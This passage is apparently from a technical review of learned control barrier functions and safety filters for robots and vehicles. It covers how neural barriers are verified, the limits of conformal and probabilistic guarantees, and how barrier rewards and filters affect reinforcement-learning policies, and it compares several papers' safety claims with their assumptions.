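In the example, q changes by 2 per unit of distance and every state lies within 0.05 of a sample, so the samples need a margin of 0.1. The sample at x = 1 has a margin of only 0.05, so the argument correctly fails to certify the function. It does certify h(x) = 0.95 − x. The last sample inside that set, at x = 0.9, has a residual of 0.15, so q is at least 0.05 up to the boundary. The certified set leaves out the strip from 0.95 to 1, which a controller could have kept safe.

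The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If L is 10 and the margin is 0.1, every state must lie within 0.01 of a sample. If distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.02, so covering a unit cube takes 50 samples per dimension. That is 2,500 samples in two dimensions, about 16 billion in six and 39 trillion in eight. Doubling the margin or halving L would cut the six-dimensional figure to about 244 million. Multiplying h by a constant does not help, because with a linear α it scales the margin and L equally.

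Robey and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and reply that demonstrations concentrate on the part of the state space where the machine should operate. But the certified set shrinks with the sampled region. To keep the learned set from extending into states without data, they surround the sampled region with a layer of artificial unsafe samples and require h ≤ −m₂ there. They use a covering argument for that layer too.

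Their planar test shows how these requirements interact. The specification is x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, but the demonstrations fill only a ring around the origin, so the learned safe set is also a ring and the harmless states in the middle count as unsafe. They describe an extension that removes the need for artificial unsafe samples in such places. Between safe and unsafe samples 0.17 apart, h must fall from at least 0.1 to at most −0.3, which requires a slope of at least about 2.4. The unsafe samples are dense enough to allow slopes of up to 9, so a solution is possible.

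Robey and colleagues checked every condition of their theorem in this example, where h was a weighted sum of 200 cosine functions. They used the steepness at each sample as the local Lipschitz constant, which is accurate only if the function does not become much steeper nearby. The constant is harder to obtain for a neural network. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large networks. Multiplying the sizes of the weight matrices gives a valid but very loose upper bound on the slope of h. The residual q also contains the gradient of h, and the only general method Robey and colleagues knew for finding that gradient's Lipschitz constant was sampling, which gives an estimate rather than a proven bound.

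Robey and colleagues' other example has two aircraft and six state variables. They trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons and tested them only in simulation. They learned one barrier from demonstrations by an automatic controller started from 400 random states, and the other from demonstrations by people steering both aircraft in a web-based simulator. In the tests, the planes started on a circle, facing each other, and avoided each other every time with either barrier. They say this "experimentally validates" forward invariance, but the simulations are evidence only for those starting positions.

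### Checking a piecewise-linear barrier exactly

A verifier can exploit the network's structure instead of treating it as an unknown function with a Lipschitz constant. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat sides and is linear on each, with a constant gradient w. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Nagumo's theorem for sets with corners, so it checks only the regions that the boundary h = 0 crosses. With unlimited inputs, a region fails only if it contains a boundary state where w·g = 0 and w·f < 0, so that h falls whatever the command.

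The corners between regions need a check of their own, as an example of theirs shows:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

The candidate is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which four ReLU neurons can represent exactly. Its safe set is a diamond. The command affects h on each of the four linear pieces, so some command satisfies the barrier condition wherever h has a gradient. But at the top corner, (0, 1), the state moves upwards at a speed of 5 whatever the command, so it leaves the set. The condition requires u ≤ −5 just to the right of the corner and u ≥ 5 just to the left, and no command satisfies both. A state that starts with x₂ = 0.3 leaves the diamond within about 0.31 seconds under any controller.

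Sampling cannot detect this failure if the loss uses the best command at each state. The condition holds everywhere except on the lines where the pieces meet, and a random sample lands on one of those lines with probability zero. The covering argument doesn't apply either, because it requires h to be twice continuously differentiable.

Zhang and colleagues solve the problem by requiring a single command at each corner that satisfies the condition on some adjoining piece and keeps the state from leaving that piece. Their algorithm divides the state space into small boxes and finds the ones the boundary may cross. It then lists the linear pieces in each of those boxes and solves an optimization problem for every piece and every intersection of pieces. The table shows the largest network of each type they verified.

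| System | State variables | Neurons in each hidden layer | Linear pieces on the boundary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial benchmark | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 3 minutes |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 hours |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 hours |
| High-order benchmark | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 seconds |

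Zhang and colleagues say that the number of state variables matters most, but the depth of the network matters as well. The two aircraft networks have 128 neurons each, and the one with two layers took 63 times as long. Almost all of that time went into listing the pieces, and checking them took 18 seconds. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) tries to reduce this time by adding a penalty during training that leaves fewer pieces at the boundary.

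General-purpose solvers did much worse. The 2023 comparison used two SMT solvers, dReal and Z3, which search for values that satisfy a logical formula, in this case a state that violates the barrier condition. On the two-dimensional benchmark, dReal finished for three small networks and Z3 for one. Both exceeded the three-hour limit on all larger networks for that benchmark, and ran for more than six hours on every aircraft network.

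The solvers also checked the barrier only with one particular controller, which is a narrower test than checking whether the barrier is valid. dReal rejected a valid barrier for the aircraft at a state where the nominal controller would lower h at a rate of 1.30. A zero command would have raised h slightly at that state, and a safety filter would have overridden the nominal command.

Corners are easier to handle once the controller is fixed. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) consider such systems, written dx/dt = f(x). They prove that the set is invariant if and only if w·f is non-negative at the boundary states of every linear piece that the boundary properly crosses. Their method therefore doesn't need to list intersections of pieces, whose number can grow exponentially. In the diamond example, the two pieces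 that meet at the top corner impose conflicting conditions on u, so the test rejects the diamond for every Lipschitz controller. Ren and colleagues also criticize earlier verifiers that treat ReLU as if it had a slope at its kink, which they say is not rigorous in a proof of invariance.

### Bounding the network over whole regions

ReLU's corners disappear if the network uses a smooth function such as tanh, but so do the linear pieces. Vertovec and colleagues verify such networks by bound propagation. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and treat each one separately:

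1. On the simplex, two straight lines enclose the curve of each neuron, one from above and one from below. Passing these bounds from layer to layer gives linear bounds on h, and a similar calculation gives linear bounds on its gradient.
2. A Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error term bounds the machine's f and g.
3. Combining these gives a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the residual q under the best admissible command.
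4. If the lower bound is non-negative on the whole simplex, the barrier condition holds there. If the upper bound is negative at a state where h is certainly non-negative, that state is a counterexample. If neither test succeeds, the algorithm splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again.

The earlier one-dimensional candidate, h = 1.05 − x, shows how the splitting works. Between x = 1 and 1.1 the residual runs from 0.05 to −0.15, so the first attempt is inconclusive. The half above 1.05 is outside the set and can be ignored. Splitting the half below 1.05 gives a piece from 1 to 1.025 that passes and a piece from 1.025 to 1.05 that contains a counterexample. For a real network the bounds are looser, so reaching a verdict takes more splits.

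The covering argument requires equally dense samples wherever the same Lipschitz constant applies, while bound propagation uses small simplices only where h or the residual is close to zero and leaves the rest of the mesh coarse.

Vertovec and colleagues verified six networks, including one for a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables and a force limit of 10 newtons. Verification took between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes on a desktop computer with an older graphics card. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 2.4 minutes and needed 9,142 simplices. The slowest had only two layers of 64 neurons but needed about three million simplices, so network size alone does not determine verification time. dReal took 11 and 30 minutes on two of these networks, where bound propagation took 2 and 6 seconds, and it timed out on two others.

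A successful check proves that, for the equations given to the verifier, every state of the set has an admissible command that satisfies the barrier condition. The spacecraft equations in the 2023 study are a linear approximation, and the proof holds for that approximation. Verification also doesn't establish that the safety filter's command is Lipschitz or that a sampled controller applies it quickly enough.

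### How often a trained barrier fails the check

The published tables contain few failures. Vertovec and colleagues report that all six of their networks passed on 100% of the state space, but they had tuned the training settings with an automated search, so this pass rate does not estimate the chance that a newly trained network is valid. Zhang and colleagues tested four networks for overlap between the learned safe set and the unsafe region. The two that completed training passed, and the two stopped after three and five passes through the training data failed. This shows that the verifier can detect a bad barrier, but four networks are too few to estimate a failure rate.

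Tools that alternate between training and checking give indirect evidence that first attempts often fail. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the usual loop. The verifier searches for a state that violates a condition, the program adds that state to the training data, and training resumes from the previous weights. The loop ends when verification succeeds or time runs out, and if time runs out, the designer has no barrier. Each repetition means that the verifier rejected a network, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that FOSSIL, a tool of this kind, often needs many cycles, each with up to 1,000 passes through the data.

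The same paper avoids the loop by defining the loss on sets of states instead of single samples. Once training converges, the barrier is valid by construction and needs no separate check. The difficulty is then reaching convergence, and the paper found that polynomial and more general nonlinear dynamics needed deeper networks than linear ones.

A designer can also avoid the problem by having the network or regression learn less. In *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022), an engineer supplies h, and the program learns only the difference between the true rate of change of h and the model's prediction. It builds the correction from functions of h that cannot be negative at the boundary, so any non-negative weights leave a proper barrier condition in place. The proof still needs a bound on the model error, which the engineer must supply, and the paper tests the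 method on a simulated pendulum with two state variables.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

The proofs above require known equations for the dynamics. An engineer who has only recordings must learn the dynamics as well as the barrier, and collecting more data near the boundary may be dangerous. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) addresses this situation with a dataset of safe and unsafe trajectories.

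A main concern with a learned barrier is that the safety filter overrides commands and so changes which states the machine visits. The machine can end up in states missing from the recorded training data, where the network's output may be meaningless. If engineers could keep running the filter, labelling the new states and retraining until nothing changed, the training data would match the states met in use. Standard results from learning theory would then bound the probability of error over that distribution. Engineers can't do this with a fixed dataset. Coverage proofs like that of Robey and colleagues instead assume that the data already cover the region where the machine will operate.

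Tabbara and Sibai train the barrier to be low at unfamiliar states. Their loss contains the three usual penalties, a term that trains h so that recorded commands leading to unsafe states violate the barrier condition, and a term that keeps h from changing sharply between consecutive states. They also add a conservative term, which takes each safe state in the data, predicts the next states under random commands using the learned dynamics, and penalizes high values of h at those predicted states. The other terms keep h high at safe states in the data, so the conservative term mostly lowers it elsewhere. A negative value can thus mean either that a state is dangerous or that the data don't cover it.

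Tabbara and Sibai compared the method with three others on a navigation task, the same task seen through overhead images, and two simulated robots with speed limits, one walking and one swimming. They report that it kept the systems safer with little loss of performance. The evidence comes from runs in those four environments, with nominal controllers trained on the same kind of data. The method has no statistical guarantee, and they say learned filters lack the theoretical guarantees of verified ones.

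In the navigation task, training treats states at least 3 units from the obstacle's edge as safe and states inside the obstacle as unsafe, and leaves out everything in between. A network that fits these labels must have its boundary h = 0 somewhere in that gap, so a good fit does not prove that the barrier condition holds where it matters most.

### A bound on the long-run error rate

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't require a correct network. In its basic form, it measures a predictor's errors on calibration data and widens each new prediction by a suitable quantile of those errors. The widened prediction then contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability is over the random draw of both the calibration data and the new case. The guarantee also assumes that the cases are equally likely to occur in any order, which isn't true of successive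 states of a moving machine.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a safety filter that adjusts itself during the run. Instead of a barrier function, the filter uses a learned reachability value, which estimates how safe a state will remain under the best commands. At each step, the network estimates the value that will follow from the nominal command. One step later, the program recomputes the estimate from the new observation and records how much too optimistic the first one was. It subtracts an allowance, based on past errors, from each new estimate. If the result is too low, the filter switches to a learned backup policy.

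A step counts as a miss if the optimism exceeds the allowance. The allowance is the quantile of past errors at level 1 − a, where a changes after every step:

a(next) = a + λ(r − miss)

Here r is the target miss rate, λ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the step is a miss and 0 otherwise. With r and λ both 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.0475 and every other step raises it by 0.0025, so a has no net change when one step in twenty is a miss. When a falls low enough, the allowance becomes infinite, the filter switches to the backup policy, and that step cannot count as a miss.

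After T steps, the share of misses differs from r by at most (max{a₁, 1 − a₁} + λ)/(λT), where a₁ is the starting value of a. If a₁ is also 0.05, this limit is 20/T. The share can therefore be as high as 25% after 100 steps, but at most 7% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. The bound applies to the average over the steps of the run, however the machine moves, and assumes no probability distribution over states.

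This average includes the steps on which the backup policy was in control. Huriot and colleagues conclude that, in the long run, at least a share 1 − r of the steps that use the nominal command meet the safety threshold, but the average doesn't imply this. Suppose the nominal command is used on 200 of 1,000 steps and all 50 misses fall on those steps. The miss rate is then 5% over the whole run but 25% over the steps that use the nominal command.

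The theorem bounds the rate of misses, not the rate of accidents. A miss is a disagreement between the same learned model's outputs before and after a step, so there is no miss if the network rates a dangerous state as safe both times. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and do not certify the backup policy as safe. They expect errors in the learned value to correlate with changes in real safety, and report fewer violations than with a fixed switching threshold in two simulated driving tasks.

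## Reinforcement learning with a barrier: what the trained policy inherits

In this section the neural network is the controller instead of the barrier, and the barrier may be a formula that an engineer has proved valid. Reinforcement learning trains such a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy tries commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each one. Training adjusts the policy's weights so that it collects more reward over time. Model-free methods do this without equations describing the machine. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety guarantee of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

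An engineer can use a barrier function as a penalty in the reward, as a filter during training, or as a filter on the deployed system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the two filters together as filters "during training or deployment", but the difference matters greatly for safety. The barrier function's safety theorem can apply to the deployed system only if the filter runs on it.

### One wall and three places for the barrier

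In the earlier example of a point on a line, dx/dt = u, the wall is at zero and the barrier condition is u ≥ −γx. The reward could be the point's speed towards the wall in metres per second, minus a penalty when the command violates the condition.

If the penalty is w times the size of the violation, a policy that maximizes the reward at each moment obeys the condition whenever w is greater than 1. If the penalty is w times the square of the violation, a small violation always gains more reward than it loses in penalty, and the best speed towards the wall is γx + 1/(2w). With w = 5 and γ = 1 per second, the point reaches the wall at 0.1 m/s and settles 10 centimetres behind it. Schoellig and colleagues note that a large enough linear penalty reproduces a hard constraint in convex problems. That result assumes an exact solution, but training only finds a network that does well on average over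 the states it visited.

A barrier penalty can also come too late. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out that a condition on the next step penalizes an unsafe action only when a violation is imminent. If the mass that started 20 metres from the wall accelerates towards it with no filter, then with gains of 2 the penalty begins after 1.92 seconds, and after 2.00 seconds no braking can prevent the collision.

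After training with a barrier penalty, some of the theorem's conditions may still hold. The barrier may be valid, the model may be exact, and a network built from the usual activation functions is Lipschitz. But training does not prove that the network's commands satisfy the barrier condition, and that would require checking the trained network over the whole safe set. Kim calls such policies "safety-informed", because a competing reward can outweigh the penalty and the unsafe commands remain available.

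A filter used only during training has a different weakness. The simulated point moves at max(k(x), −γx), where k(x) is the policy's proposal, and the theorem can cover these training runs. But the reward depends on the filtered command. At x = 1 with γ = 1, proposals of −1, −3 and −300 m/s all produce the same motion and the same reward, so training doesn't favor the first. When the engineer removes the filter, the machine carries out whatever the policy proposes. Training without a filter at least exposes the policy to collisions.

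If the deployed machine has a filter, the theorem applies to the policy and filter together, however badly the policy behaves, provided the six conditions from the first section hold. Training then affects how well the machine does its task. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. But that filter is itself learned. It runs a fixed number of search steps to find a command that a trained network rates as safe, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. The theorem's conditions have not been proved for this filter.

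A filter can also be present without enforcing its safety limit. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lowest barrier value per episode rose above zero within 20,000 training steps on a cart balancing a pole, and stayed there. On two simulated legged robots with a speed limit, it stayed near −7.8 and −18.8 throughout training. The paper reports that the filter never enforced the limit on those robots because a large error margin left its constraints trivially satisfied.

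### A robot in a crowd

Kim's crowd-navigation study compares a barrier reward with a safety filter. The robot is a single integrator in a plane that receives a new command every 0.1 seconds and must reach a goal among 10 to 20 moving obstacles. Kim trained two policies the same way, except that one also received a reward derived from a barrier function. He then tested each policy with and without the same filter, a quadratic program, in 500 held-out episodes for each crowd size.

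All four combinations did worse as the crowd grew. With 20 obstacles the results were:

| Policy | Filter at deployment | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Barrier reward | no | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Base | yes | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Barrier reward | yes | 90.2% | 9.8% |

The filter removed 44% of the base policy's collisions. The barrier reward removed 20%, lowering the collision rate from 19.4% to 15.6%. If the episodes are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the benefit of the reward could partly be chance. Kim calls it a "modest point-estimate improvement". The filter lowered the base policy's collision rate by nearly four standard errors. The two filtered policies differ by one percentage point, which is well within chance.

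In each row the two rates add up to 100%, which suggests that the robots rarely just stalled. Even with the best combination, the robots collided in about one episode in ten, although a barrier condition was in force and they could stop instantly.

### Why the filtered robot still collides

With stationary obstacles this robot would be safe doing nothing, but a moving obstacle changes h even while the robot stands still. Let h be the gap between the robot and an obstacle that approaches at speed w. The barrier condition then requires the robot to retreat at a speed of at least

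w − γh

Kim describes the obstacle's contribution as a "virtual drift" that the robot cannot control. *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes this term in its filter, with one constraint per obstacle. Without it, a filter lets the robot stand still while the obstacle runs into it.

Even with the term, the robot may be too slow. Suppose its top speed is 1 m/s, the obstacle approaches at 1.5 m/s and γ is 1 per second. When the gap is half a metre, only a straight retreat at full speed satisfies the condition, and an instant later no command does. If the robot keeps retreating, the obstacle catches it after one second.

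The robot could have escaped by sidestepping. If its radius and the obstacle's add up to half a metre and the obstacle holds its course, a sidestep at 1 m/s from the same position clears the obstacle by about 5 centimetres. The filter rules this out because a sidestep does not widen the gap at first. The distance to the obstacle is only a candidate barrier here because the obstacle is faster than the robot.

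Several obstacles can also impose constraints that no command can satisfy at the same time. Suppose one obstacle approaches from the left and another from the right, both at 1 m/s, with gaps h₁ and h₂. The first constraint requires the robot to move right at a speed of at least 1 − γh₁, and the second allows at most γh₂ − 1. With γ = 1, both can hold only if the gaps add up to at least 2 metres. Below that total, the constraints contradict each other, so a faster robot would not help. Again, moving sideways might work in practice, but it does not help satisfy either constraint.

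A machine with inertia has this problem even among stationary obstacles. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a robot that has a safe command for each of two obstacles separately but none that is safe for both, because it cannot accelerate fully in two directions at once. For example, suppose a mass with a total acceleration of at most 5 m/s² is heading into a corner, moving at 5 m/s towards each wall and 2.5 metres from both. Full braking against either wall would stop it just in time. If the braking is split equally between the two perpendicular directions, it is only 3.5 m/s² in each, and the mass hits both walls at 2.7 m/s. The paper's remedy is to compute each barrier with the reduced acceleration, which is cautious in open space but necessary inside a building.

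Constraints are compatible if at least one command satisfies all of them. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves compatibility for a family of upper and lower limits on a machine's outputs, assuming the inputs can take any value. The result does not cover crowds or robots with a top speed.

The 0.1-second interval between updates adds another error. If an obstacle moving away at 1 m/s reverses direction at the same speed just after the filter computes a command, the gap at the next update is 20 centimetres smaller than the filter predicted.

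Kim attributes the remaining collisions to competing constraints under a speed limit and to sampled execution, with its discretization errors, model mismatch and numerical tolerances. He does not report how many collisions each cause produced, so the study can't show which fix would help most.

### A filter that stays on

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019), Cheng, Orosz and colleagues presented what they call the first algorithm to combine barrier-based controllers with model-free reinforcement learning. They wanted to keep the machine safe while it learns, since a policy that has to crash in order to learn is no use on real hardware.

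The controller has a rough model of the machine and estimates the missing part from data with a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and an error band. A quadratic program corrects each command so that the next value of h is high enough even at the unfavorable end of the band. If the actuators can't achieve that, a heavily penalized slack variable ε allows h to fall short. The final command is the sum of the policy's command, the output of a second network that imitates earlier corrections, and a new correction from the program.

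The safety theorem states that the safe set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ if the program never needs slack. If the program needs some slack, but never more than a fixed ε throughout the larger set where h ≥ −ε/η, that larger set is forward invariant with the same probability. Here η is the fraction by which h may fall in one step. The theorem assumes nothing about the quality of the policy, and the filter remains part of the deployed controller.

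Cheng and colleagues set the width of the error band by a parameter, and a value of 2 gives 95% confidence at one state. Forward invariance needs the band to hold at every step. If the errors at different steps were independent, the band would hold at all of 100 steps with a probability of only 0.6%. Most misses would not take the system out of the safe set, so the 99.4% chance of at least one miss is not the chance of leaving it. But proving invariance with probability 1 − δ requires a bound that holds at all states at once, and the proof uses the band as if it were one.

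Both tests were simulations. In one, the controller had to keep a pendulum's angle within 1 radian, using a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. Two standard learning algorithms left the safe region badly during training, but both stayed inside it when the barrier was added. After the last round of training, the barrier filter no longer had to correct anything. In the other test, the controller drove the fourth of five cars in a line. Almost all trials without the barrier ended in collisions, and none with it did. One of the two algorithms never found a good driving policy, but its car remained safe with the barrier.

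Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that the algorithm "guarantees safety with high probability during the learning process". The theorem supports this only if the safe set is valid. In the conclusion, they call this a significant assumption and warn that without a valid safe set, the machine may reach states from which it cannot remain safe.

### Training with the filter and deploying without it

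Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) designed *CBF-RL* to train a policy that behaves safely after the filter is removed. They cite noisy state estimates and limited onboard computing power as reasons to remove it from a humanoid robot. Their method filters commands during training and penalizes the policy for proposing commands that the filter has to change. One part of the penalty grows with the violation of the barrier condition, and another grows with the distance between the proposed and filtered commands. With this penalty, a proposal of −3 m/s in the example of the point earns less reward than one of −1 m/s, so the two are no longer tied.

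In the navigation task, violating the barrier condition by 0.1 in a single step reduces the reward by about 14 points, while hitting an obstacle reduces it by 1. Training therefore pushes the policy much harder to satisfy the barrier condition than to avoid collisions.

The paper's theorem concerns the filter in the simulator. It takes a single integrator that moves in steps of Δt and a controller that satisfies the continuous-time barrier condition at every state. It also assumes a bounded set that the stepped motion never leaves, which may be larger than the safe set. After k steps,

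h ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(0) − μ/(αΔt)

where α is the gain in the barrier condition and μ bounds the error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. Yang and colleagues conclude that a simple formula can replace an optimization program in training, which matters when 4,096 simulations run in parallel.

For a single round obstacle, the result is better than the formula suggests. The distance to a disc is convex, so the linear estimate is never too high, and at each sample h is at least 1 − αΔt times its previous value. However, the navigation task uses the smallest distance to any obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever two obstacles are equally near. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable h, and it does not involve the trained network.

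Yang and colleagues tested the effect of each component on a planar robot in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Barrier used in training | Filter at deployment | No filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and filter | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9 |
| None | not tested | 51.4 |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse without it than the policy trained without a barrier, as the example of the point predicts. Without a deployment filter, using the training filter as well as the reward raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 environments. When the robot's motion included random disturbances, the gain was larger, from 87.6% to 91.7%.

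Yang and colleagues also trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The single-integrator theorem establishes little about this robot, because it models the body as a point that obeys velocity commands, while the network sets target positions for 12 leg joints 50 times a second. On hardware, the robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high. A policy without the barrier terms caught its feet on those steps and stumbled.

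The abstract describes the method as "enabling safe deployment without the need for an online safety filter". It fairly presents this as a practical demonstration, separate from the theorem. But a reader who takes "safe" to mean forward invariance will be misled, because 73 of the 1,000 simulated runs failed without the filter, compared with 10 when it stayed on. Yang and colleagues write that for ordinary safety filters to provide a guarantee, "the filter must remain in the loop at deployment".

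### Claims beside their assumptions

Other recent papers make stronger claims and prove more. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) build a backup filter into the policy as its last layer, so it can't be left out at deployment. For the backup manoeuvre, a learned policy steers the machine into a small region around a resting state, where a simple controller with a proof takes over.

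The learned backup policy can't invalidate the safety proof, because the filter simulates the manoeuvre from a state before counting that state as safe. A poorly trained policy shrinks the safe set but doesn't add unsafe states to it. Only the small region needs a certificate. The method handled a quadrotor model with ten state variables.

The vehicle method of Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee uses the same barrier as a reward in early training, as a filter in later training, and as a filter on the road. It predicts how the vehicles would move if they all braked to a standstill along their routes, and applies a discrete-time barrier condition to the smallest clearance during that braking. The filter therefore always has at least one solution, which is to start braking.

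*LEARN* (2025) adds a conventional safety filter to a learned policy for groups of quadrotors. The table gives the wording of the claims in these papers, and in those by Yang and colleagues and Huriot and colleagues, alongside what each claim depends on.

| Source | Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | "performant and scalable, while maintaining provable safety" | Known dynamics without randomness, a proven region around rest, a start inside the safe set, exact enforcement of the constraints and fast enough sampling |
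| Xu and colleagues | "keeps its safety guarantee at every step" | A stepped vehicle model, safety at the sampling instants only, a start from which collisions are avoidable, and cooperative vehicles that share states and routes without delay |
| *LEARN* | the program guarantees a command that "satisfies the safety constraint defined by" h | A program that has a solution, and a valid barrier if the constraint is to keep the quadrotor safe later |
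| Yang and colleagues | "enabling safe deployment without the need for an online safety filter" | Success rates in simulation and runs on one robot model |
| Huriot and colleagues | "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee" | A long run, and learned safety values that track real safety |

Yun and colleagues' proof supports their claim if "provable" is taken to refer to the equations in the simulator. Like other backup filters, theirs checks only a finite number of points on the simulated escape. They acknowledge this and cover the stretches between those points with an argument that needs smooth dynamics and a fast control rate.

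Xu and colleagues also claim no more than they prove. Ordinary traffic violates the third of their numbered assumptions, which concerns cooperation and perfect communication. In a simulation based on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, their policies cut the median travel time by 14% without a collision. But the guarantee covers only vehicles that share their states and routes, and human drivers don't broadcast theirs.

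The statement in *LEARN* is correct whenever the program has a solution, but it concerns only the present command and does not establish recursive feasibility. The filter also has separate constraints for other quadrotors, obstacles, walls, floor and ceiling, and these constraints can conflict, as they do in a crowd.

A guarantee can also stop applying when someone modifies the controller. *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception* describes an existing controller as having "proven safety and convergence guarantees", then replaces its single barrier with one for each obstacle. The modified controller keeps more distance from nearby obstacles, but a proof for one constraint doesn't by itself cover many constraints.

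Kim's advice for authors would settle most of these cases. Besides proving that a candidate barrier is valid, Kim asks them to state the set and domain on which they claim safety, and whether the claim holds in continuous time or at the sampling times.

### The case for a filter without a proof

An uncertified filter can still be useful. A policy from model-free training has no safety guarantee to begin with, and a verified barrier may not exist for a robot with dozens of state variables. In the crowd tests by Kim and the navigation tests by Yang and colleagues, policies with a filter failed less often than the same policies without one.

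Learned filters can also work well in tests. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy trained through a fixed learned filter had a 100% safety rate, but this depended on details of the training. Cutting the maximum safety penalty to a quarter reduced safety, while doubling it left the safety rate unchanged and slightly lowered the task reward. Safety also fell when the training data excluded runs of the backup policy, possibly because the learned safety estimate was then applied to states the data didn't cover.

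An uncertified filter can do harm as well. The robot that the filter sends straight back in front of a faster obstacle would have been better off stepping aside, and a good policy might have chosen to. A comparison like Kim's, which runs the same policy with and without the filter in the same conditions, detects this harm on average but does not show which collisions the filter caused. To find those, an engineer has to replay the same episodes both ways and pick out the ones that went wrong only with the filter on.
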